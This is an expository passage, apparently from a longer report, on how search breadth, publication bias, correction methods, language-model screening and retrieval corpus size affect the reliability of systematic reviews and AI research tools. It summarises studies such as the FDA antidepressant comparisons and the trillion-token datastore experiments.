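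For outcomes measured on a scale, such as the length of an illness, the average shift in the estimate was tiny, about 0.01 or less on a standardized scale. The width of the confidence interval changed more, by an average factor of 1.09 to 1.28 depending on the field and the databases. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for mean squared error if databases omit trials more or less at random, because losing trials then affects the chance error, σ²/*n*, but not the bias.

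However, the 9% to 28% changes in interval width could be in either direction, because Hartling and colleagues ignored direction when they calculated the ratios. They recorded a factor of 2 whether an interval doubled or shrank to half its width. Intervals can shrink when trials are missing, because a trial that disagrees with the others adds uncertainty. In one respiratory meta-analysis, seven trials gave an odds ratio of 0.35, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.01. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the treatments, so this result just missed significance. The six trials in MEDLINE and BIOSIS gave 0.26, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60, and the four in MEDLINE and Embase gave 0.14, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.53. Both narrower searches produced a stronger and apparently more certain result than the full one.

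In such cases, Hartling and colleagues found no consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate treatment effects, and they suggest that searching fewer databases may not introduce bias. Their data limit this conclusion because the typical meta-analysis had only three or four trials. A narrower search often missed none of them, but missing even one could change the result a great deal. The study also used the original reviews as its standard of comparison, so it could not measure the effect of trials those reviews had missed. And 56 of the 780 trials were in none of the ten databases, so reviewers must have found them some other way.

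### What each extra database finds

Hartling and colleagues checked whether a database contained a trial, which is easier than finding the trial through a search. Bramer and colleagues measured what searches had retrieved, using records a librarian kept at the time. The table shows how the results changed as they added databases to Embase, the best single database.

| Databases searched | Records to screen | Relevant papers found | Recall | Extra records per extra paper |
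|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embase | 85,521 | 1,500 | 85.9% | – |
| + MEDLINE | 100,444 | 1,621 | 92.8% | 123 |
| + Google Scholar | 106,334 | 1,674 | 95.9% | 111 |
| + Web of Science | 125,257 | 1,716 | 98.3% | 451 |

Google Scholar added relatively few records, partly because the librarian usually took only its first 200 results. Web of Science, a large multidisciplinary index, found 42 more papers but added nearly 19,000 records. The final recall of 98.3% slightly overstates how well the searches did, because it leaves out 84 papers that the reviewers found by other means, such as checking reference lists. With those papers included, the four databases found about 94%.

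Recall in some individual reviews was also well below the average. The four databases found every relevant paper in nearly three-quarters of the reviews, but only 79% of relevant papers in the worst case. Embase and MEDLINE together reached 95% recall in only 48% of reviews. Bramer and colleagues then checked which databases 200 recent reviews had used and estimated that about 60% of published reviews fail to reach 95% recall. The estimate assumes that other teams search as well as this one librarian, who had years of practice and a method designed for the job. If they are less skilled, the true share may be higher.

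The best additional source depends on the topic. Cochrane describes a review of social interventions in which databases such as MEDLINE yielded only 4 of 69 relevant studies, while a transport database yielded about half. But in a review of exercise for cancer patients, a sports database added nothing. Choosing a suitable source can therefore matter more than adding another general one, but it's hard to know in advance which specialist source will help.

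### Why low recall often leaves the answer intact

Many searches miss relevant studies, but missing them seldom changes the results of meta-analyses. The main reason is that recall counts every study equally, whereas a meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies.

Suppose eight trials with 1,000 participants each find that vitamin D cuts colds by 10%, and two trials with 100 participants each find a 30% cut. Weighted by the number of participants, the combined estimate is a 10.5% cut. A search that misses both small trials has a recall of only 80%, but the estimate only falls to 10%. Now suppose there are three trials with 100 participants each, two finding a 10% cut and one finding a 30% cut. Missing the last one lowers the estimate from 16.7% to 10%.

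In *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates*, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020) found that shortened searches tended to miss smaller trials. They reran the searches for 47 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened forms, using MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL singly or together, with or without checking reference lists. Searching Embase alone missed the most, losing 14% of the trials but only 4% of the participants in the median review. The trials that a MEDLINE search missed had a median of 100 participants, against 135 for those it found.

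The shortened searches gave exactly the same estimate in 34% to 79% of the meta-analyses, depending on the search. In 6% to 13%, the estimate pointed the opposite way or could no longer be calculated, although none of the reversed estimates was statistically significant. Unlike Hartling and colleagues, Ewald and colleagues tracked the direction of the changes and found that shortened searches did not consistently make treatments look better or worse. Standard errors grew by an average of 2% to 6%.

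The worst case came from missing unpublished data, not from the choice among those databases. In one meta-analysis, two of the five trials had unpublished data from a company, and together they carried 82.5% of the weight. None of the shortened searches found these two trials, and leaving them out changed the estimate by a factor of up to 2.39. A search that performs excellently on average can still miss the most important evidence on a particular question.

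### When the conclusion changes

An estimate can stay much the same while the conclusion becomes less certain. In the first part of the same project, *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) took 60 Cochrane reviews and asked each review's authors whether they would change their conclusions if they had only the studies found by a shortened search. The researchers treated a 10% rate of changed conclusions as acceptable. Their protocol, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (2016), took that figure from a survey of 334 people in 33 countries, who would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer to get a quick one.

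When a loss of certainty counted as a change, every shortened search failed the test. Searching Embase alone changed 27% of conclusions. The widest shortened search, which used all three databases and reference lists, changed 8%, but the confidence interval ran from 3% to 18%, so the researchers could not rule out a rate above 10%. When only a reversal counted, searching two databases, or one database plus reference lists, led to an opposite conclusion in only about 2% of reviews, with an interval from 0% to 9%.

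A narrower search was thus much more likely to weaken a conclusion than to reverse it. This is fairly reassuring as long as someone notices that studies are missing. The review authors could see which ones were missing, and they lowered their confidence. An AI tool that has run only the narrow search has no fuller set of studies to compare with, so it may state the weaker conclusion as firmly as the stronger one.

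Hartling and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which omitting databases seemed to matter more. In 2003, Sampson and colleagues found that 10% of 968 trials were in Embase but not in MEDLINE. Adding the Embase trials to 24 meta-analyses reduced the estimated treatment effect by 8%. A later analysis of 44 reviews on diabetes found that searching MEDLINE alone would miss trials that could affect the result 34% of the time. But in 2015, Halladay and colleagues compared PubMed, the free search service that includes MEDLINE, with all available sources in 50 Cochrane reviews, and found that the conclusion differed in only one.

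The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. The diabetes analysis counted missed trials that *could* affect a result, which is a much weaker criterion than an actual change of conclusion. Halladay and colleagues required at least ten studies per meta-analysis, and leaving one or two out of a large set usually doesn't change the result. The databases have also expanded since 2003, so a trial that was then only in Embase might now be in both databases.

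The measured effect of wider searching also depends on which reviews are counted. An average over all reviews is closer to zero because it includes the many in which the narrower search missed nothing. In *How important are comprehensive literature searches and the assessment of trial quality*, Egger, Jüni and colleagues (2003) measured how much estimates changed when they dropped trials from journals that MEDLINE did not index. The estimate changed by less than 5% in 48% of the 66 meta-analyses that contained such trials, and in 79% of all 159 meta-analyses in the sample. The 79% figure is more useful for setting a general search policy, and the 48% figure for judging a search already known to have missed trials.

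### Are hard-to-find trials worse?

Egger and colleagues raised the possibility that including hard-to-find trials could make a review less reliable, if those trials tend to be badly designed. They studied meta-analyses that were based on thorough searches and included at least five trials, and compared three kinds of hard-to-find trials with the rest. To compare quality, they used Cochrane reviewers' judgments of two safeguards, concealment and blinding. Concealment keeps staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get, and blinding keeps patients, staff or assessors from knowing who received which treatment.

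| Hard-to-find trials | Average benefit compared with other trials | Adequate concealment | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 7% smaller | 34% (others 41%) | 45% (others 66%) |
| Not in English | 16% larger | 25% (others 36%) | 47% (others 67%) |
| Not in MEDLINE | 6% larger | 22% (others 30%) | 56% (others 56%) |

The evidence that these trials are worse is mixed. Unpublished and non-English trials used blinding much less often, but trials outside MEDLINE used it just as often as the others, and the differences in concealment could all be due to chance. The differences in benefit could also be due to chance, except for non-English trials. When Egger and colleagues adjusted for quality, the differences in benefit barely changed. They suspect this is because Cochrane reviewers had judged quality inconsistently, but it also means that poor quality remains an unproven explanation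 for the larger effects.

The table shows that a wider search can raise or lower the estimated benefit of a treatment. Adding unpublished trials tends to lower it, and adding trials in other languages tends to raise it. Sampson and colleagues found that trials missing from MEDLINE made treatments look less effective, but in this sample such trials made treatments look slightly more effective.

Trial quality had a much clearer effect. In 39 meta-analyses, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment reported benefits 21% larger on average than well-concealed trials did. Removing the trials with inadequate or unclear concealment reduced the estimated benefit in 29 of the 39, and the estimate changed by more than 10% in 21. Significance at the 5% level changed in 16, nearly always from significant to non-significant. By comparison, removing unpublished trials changed significance in 4 of 60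 meta-analyses, removing non-English trials in none of 50, and removing trials outside MEDLINE in 2 of 66.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of quality. Poorly concealed trials carried about half of the weight in a typical meta-analysis, compared with 10% to 16% for the hard-to-find groups, and removing half of the data will make many results lose statistical significance even if those data are sound. But losing data at random would raise estimates about as often as it lowered them. Three-quarters of the estimates moved toward a smaller benefit, which suggests that the weak trials were inflating the results. Egger and colleagues concluded that when resources are limited, "thorough quality assessments should take precedence over extensive literature searches".

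For AI research tools, this is a reason to put effort into judging sources before adding more. The web contains far more unreliable material than a medical database, so widening a web search without a quality check is probably riskier than widening the search was in any of these studies.

### Language models as screeners

Human labor is one of the main reasons to keep a search narrow, and language models can now do part of it very cheaply. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three topics in materials science, including machine learning in concrete research. After running keyword searches in a bibliographic database, the researchers gave each model rules for inclusion and the title and abstract of every paper in a sample. They then compared its decisions with those of human experts on 200 to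 440 papers per topic.

The models were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of relevant papers a model keeps and the share of irrelevant papers it rejects. Seven of the 11 models scored above 0.90 on every topic, and the best averaged 0.97. One of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, could screen 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes for $41. A person reading two abstracts a minute would need about 83 hours.

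These prices weaken the economic case against wide searching. In the Rotterdam reviews, adding Web of Science meant screening 18,923 more records to find 42 more papers. That would take one person about 158 hours, or cost about $78 with the model. There would still be a saving if a person then checked everything the model kept.

That check would be necessary because irrelevant records vastly outnumber relevant ones. A model that keeps 97% of relevant papers and rejects 97% of irrelevant ones would correctly keep about 41 of the 18,923 extra records and wrongly keep about 570. More than nine in ten of the papers it kept would not belong in the review. Reviewers deal with this by reading the full text of whatever passes the first screen. An agent that skipped that stage would be writing its report mostly from irrelevant papers.

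Accurate screening also cannot recover a paper that the search never returned. If a search finds 86% of the relevant studies, as Embase alone did, and a model keeps 97% of those, the two steps together find only about 83%. Li and colleagues measured screening and took the keyword search as given. To measure both steps in a deep research agent, researchers could give it the question from a published review and count how many of the included studies it retrieves. They would have to block access to the review, since the agent could otherwise copy its reference list. They should also report the share of the review's participants that the retrieved studies cover, because missing one large trial can matter more than missing several small ones. They should check any extra studies the agent finds against the review's eligibility rules before counting them as mistakes, since the reviewers may have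 missed them.

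## Publication bias: when the whole published record leans one way

Narrower database searches seldom change the result of a systematic review, partly because the trials they miss have mixed results. Publication bias keeps trials out of the literature because of their results, so the missing trials lean one way, and even a search that finds every published trial will reproduce the full skew.

### How unfavorable results disappear

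Publication bias can begin before researchers submit a paper. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results (those that showed no effect). Journals may then reject some of the null results they receive.

Published results can also mislead. Suppose a vitamin D trial was designed to count colds and found no difference, but the people taking vitamin D recovered slightly faster. The researchers could switch outcomes and present recovery time as the main result. They could also switch the analysis. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, 2011) describes a review of antidepressant trials in which the published analyses mostly left out patients who had dropped out, while the analyses companies must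 send to regulators included them. Some patients drop out because a drug isn't working, so leaving them out makes the drug look better. Researchers can also report a negative result accurately in the body of a paper but stress the favorable findings in the abstract, a practice known as spin.

Registered reports, which a journal reviews and decides whether to publish based on the question and methods before the study takes place, give some idea of the combined effect. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of the difference may instead arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

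### Missing at random and missing in one direction

If 100 trials test a treatment whose true effect is 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.20, about 17 will by chance produce a significantly positive estimate, meaning one above about 0.39. Those estimates will average 0.50, and the other 83 will average 0.14.

If journals published 34 of the 100 trials at random, the expected average would still be 0.20. If they published all 17 significant trials and only 17 of the other 83, the average would be 0.32. Selective publication therefore biases the average, and reading more of the published trials would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the truth, as with the biased sources in the earlier example.

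### The antidepressant trials

Researchers usually cannot see what is missing from the published record, but drug approval in the United States gives them a way to check. A company that wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. The FDA also receives each trial's plan in advance, which makes it hard for the company to switch outcomes unnoticed.

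In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008). The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative. All but one of the positive trials appeared in journals. Of the negative trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 appeared as negative. Someone who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 (94%) as apparently positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

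The published trials also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The standardized effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores, averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. British guideline writers had proposed 0.5 as a clinically important effect, a level that 4 of the 12 drugs exceeded in the published data and none exceeded in the FDA's data.

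Because the inflation was uneven, it also distorted comparisons between drugs. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012) calculated the probability that each of the 12 drugs was the most effective. For mirtazapine, it was 30% based on the published trials but 7% based on the FDA's data. An AI tool that found every published trial could therefore have recommended mirtazapine too strongly.

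*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, and published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Negative, and published as negative | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
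| Negative, but published as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Negative, and unpublished | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and Turner and colleagues report that open reporting of negative trials rose from 11% to 47%. The 11% comes from their later count for the older drugs, 4 of 37. For the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, they found no selective reporting.

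The two newer trials in the "published as positive" row show how hard spin can be to detect. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and both failed. A single paper reported them, pooling their results and handling dropouts differently from the way planned. The pooled result was significant and the abstract highlighted it, so an agent that read only the abstract would have recorded a success. The paper didn't mention that the individual trials had failed until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results by the planned method, they got an effect of just 0.10, which was not significant.

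Policy probably contributed to the improvement. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish trials only if researchers had registered them in advance, and a 2007 US law required registration for many trials. But Turner and colleagues point out that lawsuits and publicity had put particular pressure on antidepressant makers, so other fields may have improved less. They also had only four drugs to study and could not test whether the remaining inflation was statistically significant. The inflation disappeared when they counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that may be misleading, since the FDA selects doses partly because they did well in trials.

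The FDA's files are also incomplete. Ioannidis notes that they exclude trials outside the approval process and drugs that companies never brought to the FDA because early results were poor. The true effects may therefore be smaller than they appear in the FDA's data.

### Psychology experiments and their replications

Psychology has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so researchers have used large replications as a standard of comparison. In these replications, many laboratories run the same experiment to a plan registered in advance and report the result however it turns out. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 topics that had both a replication of this kind and a meta-analysis of the earlier literature. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those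 in the replications.

Kvarven and colleagues suspected that publication bias and selective reporting caused the gap between meta-analyses and replications. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) accept that the gap is real but doubt that publication bias explains all of it. They reanalyzed 13 of the topics under the worst-case assumption that every significant result in the expected direction was published only because of bias. When they excluded those results and pooled the rest, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but on 8 of the 13 topics the pooled effect was still larger than the effect in the replication.

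Lewis and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain some of the remainder. One topic was whether imagining a friendly meeting with a member of another social group makes people more willing to have a real one. The earlier studies chose groups to suit local circumstances, while 34 of the 35 replication sites, spread over nine countries, used Muslims as the group. Using the same group almost everywhere may have weakened the effect in places where another group would have been more relevant. They also found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of estimates, so the published literature still gave a fair idea of which effects were larger.

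The worst case in the reanalysis is less extreme than it sounds because it assumes that the published null results are a fair sample of all null results. If researchers had adjusted their analyses to strengthen a weak result and still fallen short of significance, or if journals preferred near misses to clear failures, those results would also be biased. Publication bias could then explain more of the gap than the reanalysis implies.

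### Funnel plots and statistical corrections

When no outside standard exists, reviewers look for signs of missing studies in the published results. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. The results of small studies vary more by chance, so the dots should spread out toward the bottom like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results have gone unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

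The antidepressant trials show how unreliable this check can be. Trinquart and colleagues drew funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs and saw no such gap in any of them, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. A funnel plot can also suggest publication bias where there is none. Ioannidis describes a lopsided plot of trials taken from the FDA's files, which publication bias could not have affected. Small trials may report larger effects for other reasons, such as enrolling sicker patients.

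Some corrections use the same pattern. The PET method (precision-effect test) fits a line through the studies:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,SE_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the effect in study *i*, *SE<sub>i</sub>* is its standard error, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the part of the effect the line doesn't explain. The corrected estimate is *β*<sub>0</sub>, the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.3 find an average effect of 0.5, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.3. The line falls by 0.1 for each 0.1 drop in standard error, so it reaches 0.2 when the standard error is zero. A variant called PEESE uses the squared standard error instead and works better when there is a real effect. PET-PEESE uses PET to test for an effect, then reports the PEESE estimate if the test finds one and the PET estimate otherwise.

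Selection models instead estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and give the published null results extra weight to compensate. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, each published null result would count five times.

*Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) tested a dozen corrections on the 15 psychology topics. The replications had found a significant effect on eight topics and none on the other seven. The table compares several corrections with an ordinary meta-analysis. Trim and fill adds imaginary studies to make the funnel symmetrical. RoBMA, which Bartoš and colleagues developed, averages 36 models and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the replication results.

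| Method | Average effect, as a multiple of the replications' | Typical error | Effects found where the replication found none | Effects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.31 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Trim and fill | 2.32 | 0.26 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Selection model (3PSM) | 2.19 | 0.25 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.26 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| RoBMA | 1.16 | 0.16 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

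PET-PEESE and RoBMA removed most of the inflation on average, but they were less successful on individual topics. PET-PEESE missed half of the effects the replications found. RoBMA made few mistakes, partly because its results were inconclusive on 12 of the 15 topics.

Which correction method works best also depends on the data. Trinquart and colleagues applied a regression similar to PET and a selection model to the published antidepressant trials. The uncorrected estimates for the 12 drugs differed from the FDA's data by an average of 0.11. The selection model reduced this difference to 0.04, while the regression overcorrected for every drug and raised it to 0.15. For fluoxetine (Prozac), the regression estimated almost no effect (0.004), compared with 0.256 in the FDA's data. Trinquart and colleagues recommend using such corrections to test whether a conclusion is fragile, not to produce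 a definitive estimate.

Correcting for publication bias may change confidence in the answer more than its direction. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2023) applied RoBMA to 406 psychology meta-analyses. The median probability that the effect existed fell from 97% to 53%. The share of meta-analyses with strong evidence for an effect dropped from 56% to 25%, but the share with strong evidence *against* an effect hardly rose, from 4.7% to 5.2%. Most of the others became inconclusive. An AI tool that repeated the uncorrected results would often have greatly overstated the certainty of an effect, even where the effect was real.

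Those figures depend on the method. An earlier analysis of the same collection, which chose a correction to suit each meta-analysis, found that publication bias inflated effects only slightly. RoBMA can overcorrect if researchers have heavily manipulated their analyses. In 39% of the meta-analyses, the probability of an effect changed by no more than five percentage points.

### When AI systems read the published record

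AI tools can absorb publication bias from the papers they retrieve and from their training. In *Dead Science Walking* (2026), Chauhan argues that they may also amplify it. He defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts the 36% of studies that succeeded in a well-known replication project from a published success rate of 92%, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. Rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points.

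Chauhan then assumes that retrieval multiplies the bias by 1.4, writing by 1.3 and automated review by 1.2, for a total amplification of about 2.18. None of these multipliers comes from measurements of a working AI system, and Chauhan calls them first-order estimates. The retrieval figure is especially weak because Chauhan bases it partly on evidence that researchers publish strong results more often than null ones. That selection happens before retrieval, and the null result gap already includes it. The 2.18 therefore illustrates how biases could compound, but it is not evidence that AI reports double the bias in the literature.

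The paper's account of how errors could spread is more convincing. Several AI systems might read the same skewed literature and reach the same false conclusion. If later systems cited the resulting reports as separate evidence, the conclusion would appear to have independent support. Copied press releases create the same problem, but here the reports would share an error caused by missing studies.

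Lee is more hopeful. Null results once had little value to other researchers because finding the relevant ones took too long, but language models can now search them quickly. Lee's paper proposes an experiment but contains no new data. Researchers would describe 200 to 500 completed clinical trials to language models, withhold the results, and ask how likely each trial was to succeed. Some models would also be given related trials that had succeeded, some would be given failures, and some would be given both. Lee predicts that models given only successes would make worse forecasts than models given no related trials. If so, retrieval from a skewed record could make AI-generated research less reliable than it would be without retrieval.

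There is some direct evidence that models favor positive claims. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues gave 26 language models the research puzzles behind recent preprints and asked them to propose hypotheses. Only 0.8% of the preprints contained a prediction that an expected effect would be absent, and every model made such predictions far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had made one, no model did. Deep research agents with live web search rarely made them either. Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training data as one possible cause, but they did not test it. Their results concern the hypotheses models propose, and models may not show the same tendency when they summarize evidence.

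*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) reports that spin in the abstracts of cancer trials misled 22 language models more easily than it misled human experts. The models also seemed to carry the spin into plain-language summaries. But they could generally recognize it, and suitable instructions reduced its influence. A tool could therefore limit the effect of spin without finding new sources, although instructions cannot restore a result that the abstract leaves out.

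### Does a hopeful query find hopeful studies?

Chauhan argues that retrieval may favor positive findings because of how search systems match text. Many AI tools use a dense retriever, which converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The query "vitamin D prevents colds" closely resembles an abstract that concludes "vitamin D prevented colds". It may be less similar to one that reports "no significant difference in respiratory infections", though both trials are relevant. But "vitamin D did not prevent colds" shares nearly all its words with the query, so a null result worded that way might rank just as high. Negative findings are also less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords, which are often the only parts of a paper that a search covers.

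The closest test, *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024), examined the top five documents that several retrievers returned for two-sided questions of opinion. When a retriever failed to return both sides, it returned the supporting side significantly more often than the opposing one. Retrievers also tended to return documents that agreed with the query, so a search for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" would tend to bring up documents that share that view.

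A retriever can also favor an answer that the query doesn't mention. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight dense retrievers on factual questions. Passages ranked higher if they mentioned the answer that the retriever already scored as likely, even when they did not answer the question. If a retriever learned from a literature full of positive results, it might favor positive studies even when the query is neutral, but Avigad and colleagues did not test this.

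*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) found that chatbots answering medical questions were more likely to retrieve larger trials. This tendency could reduce bias and partly offset the others, because large trials are harder to leave unpublished and less likely to exaggerate an effect by chance.

Researchers could test Chauhan's claim directly by pairing positive and null trials that match in topic, size and quality, then searching for them with "vitamin D prevents colds", "vitamin D does not prevent colds" and "effect of vitamin D on colds". If positive trials rank higher for the neutral query too, rewording the query will not be enough to remove the bias. If each query instead favors trials that agree with its wording, an agent could reduce the bias with little extra work by searching for both answers.

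### Which additional sources help

Publication bias affects which journal articles exist, so finding more articles does little to correct it. Adding reviews that pool those articles, news stories about them or AI-generated summaries also does little. Ten meta-analyses of the older antidepressants, all based on published trials, would agree on an effect size of around 0.41, which is too high.

Sources that record studies regardless of their results are much more useful. Gøtzsche gives several examples:

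- **Surgery.** In three published trials of hernia surgery, one technique did significantly better than another. After researchers shared their unpublished data, there were 13 trials, and the other technique did significantly better.
- **Childhood depression.** British guideline writers would have recommended antidepressants on the basis of the published trials, but not on the basis of all the trials.
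- **Diabetes.** A legal settlement forced a drug company to post its trial results online. This allowed independent researchers to analyze 42 trials of rosiglitazone, 27 of them unpublished, and show that the drug caused heart attacks.

Gøtzsche chose these cases to argue for open data, so they are more dramatic than average. Unpublished trials made much less difference in the reviews that Egger and colleagues studied, but the reviewers could include only the unpublished trials they managed to find.

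Each of these sources has gaps. Regulatory files cover only products that went through approval, and they can take a lot of work to read. Registered reports aren't selected by their results, but they cover few questions. More than 300 journals offered the format by 2021, but Turner and colleagues found that major medical journals had been slow to adopt it. Trial registers cover far more studies, but many entries have no results. US law requires researchers to post results for many trials, but the government has hardly enforced it, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

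Chauhan proposes databases of null results that describe each study's methods and outcome and that AI systems could search. Lee warns that unsorted failures could add more noise than information, because a null result can come from a badly run experiment as well as a sound one. The databases would therefore need the same quality checks as any other source.

Even a register entry without results can improve a report's calibration. Suppose an agent finds 12 published trials of vitamin D and colds, nearly all positive, and a register lists 20 completed trials. The agent does not know the results of the other eight, but it can report that they are missing and state its conclusion less firmly. If it had searched only for articles, the 12 trials would have looked like all the evidence.

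## Experiments on corpus size, corpus quality and number of documents

The designers of an AI research tool can decide how large a corpus it searches, what the corpus contains and how many documents the language model reads. Researchers have varied all three in experiments using questions with known answers. Larger corpora improved accuracy when the added documents contained answers and reduced it when they didn't. Giving the model more documents to read helped up to a point, after which many models did worse.

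### What a trillion-token corpus added

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. About 83% of it came from general web pages, and the rest from books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, computer code and other specialist sources. For each question, a retriever picked the top three passages and added them to the model's prompt. They also tested random subsets of the corpus to see how performance changed with size.

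The table shows scores for Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023.

| Questions | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search engine queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Scores on the first three sets rose steadily as the corpus grew. On Natural Questions, the whole corpus did no better or worse than Wikipedia alone, despite having over a trillion more tokens. Wikipedia was already the ideal source for that set because annotators took the reference answers from it.

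The gains on medical questions were small, and a corpus of books alone scored slightly higher (39.8) than the whole corpus. Shao and colleagues suspect that these questions depend more on reasoning than on recalling facts, and that their corpus lacked the right medical sources. PubMed articles made up less than 0.5% of it.

The extra material did little harm because the retriever rarely selected it. For medical questions, the retriever selected scientific papers far more often than their share of the corpus would suggest. However, it often ranked useful passages within the top 500 but outside the top three. Scores on trivia and search queries improved when a slower, more accurate model re-ranked those 500 passages before choosing three. A hypothetical perfect ranker, which had access to the right answers, raised scores further.

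Shao and colleagues also tried cleaning the corpus. Removing duplicates helped on Natural Questions as the corpus grew, probably because copies of one passage can otherwise take up all three places in the retrieved results. Quality filters made little difference, perhaps because most of the text had already passed through similar ones. But these filters checked for problems such as the wrong language or too many symbols, not for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing unreliable sources would help.

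### Growth without new answers

Some of the documents Shao and colleagues added to their corpus contained answers and others were distractors, so their results show the net effect. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, measured only the harm from adding documents. They used 500 questions about a fictional company and a synthetic collection of its emails, chats, tickets and other records. Their smallest corpus had 1,144 documents, including every document they had identified as necessary to answer the questions and 326 traps, which covered the right topic but gave the wrong version, date or decision. They then added background documents in 27 steps until the corpus had 511,959, which could only make the answers harder to find because the smallest corpus already contained them.

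The study compared several ways of searching. BM25, a long-established formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. A dense retriever ranks them by similarity of meaning. With either method, a language model answered from the top five passages. In a third method, which used no ranking, an agent using the same language model browsed the folders, searched for exact phrases and opened files, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. The scores below, out of 100, measure how complete the answers were, with credit only for correct ones.

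| Search method | 1,144 documents | 21,614 | 131,876 | 511,959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 64.9 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| Browsing agent | 77.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 | 30.7 |
| Dense retriever | 58.1 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 29.9 |

Every method got worse as the corpus grew. The browsing agent was slightly ahead in the smallest corpora, but BM25 overtook it at about 10 million tokens, or roughly 8,000 documents. The agent had trouble finding documents, not understanding them. In a sample of 150 questions at full size, it found at least one of the necessary documents for only 39% of questions, compared with 72% for BM25. The agent scored 85.9 on the questions where it found one, and BM25 scored 73.8 on the questions where it did.

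Wang and colleagues therefore gave the agent BM25 as its search tool. On the same 150 questions with the full corpus, this combination scored 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 alone and 36.9 for the browsing agent. It also needed only about 6 model calls per question instead of 36. Deep research agents work much more like this combination than like the browsing agent, since they also rely on ranked search results. The combination had scored 90.1 with the smallest corpus, so repeated searching reduced the drop in score from a larger corpus but did not eliminate it.

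BM25's lead over the dense retriever may not hold in other collections. The questions contained exact names and terms, and the traps resembled the right documents in meaning but differed in detail. Both features favor a method that matches words. When the researchers reworded the questions, the browsing agent beat BM25 by 73.3 to 63.9 in the smallest corpus. They tested reworded questions only in small corpora, so we don't know at what corpus size BM25 would overtake the agent on such questions.

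### Curated and open corpora in medicine

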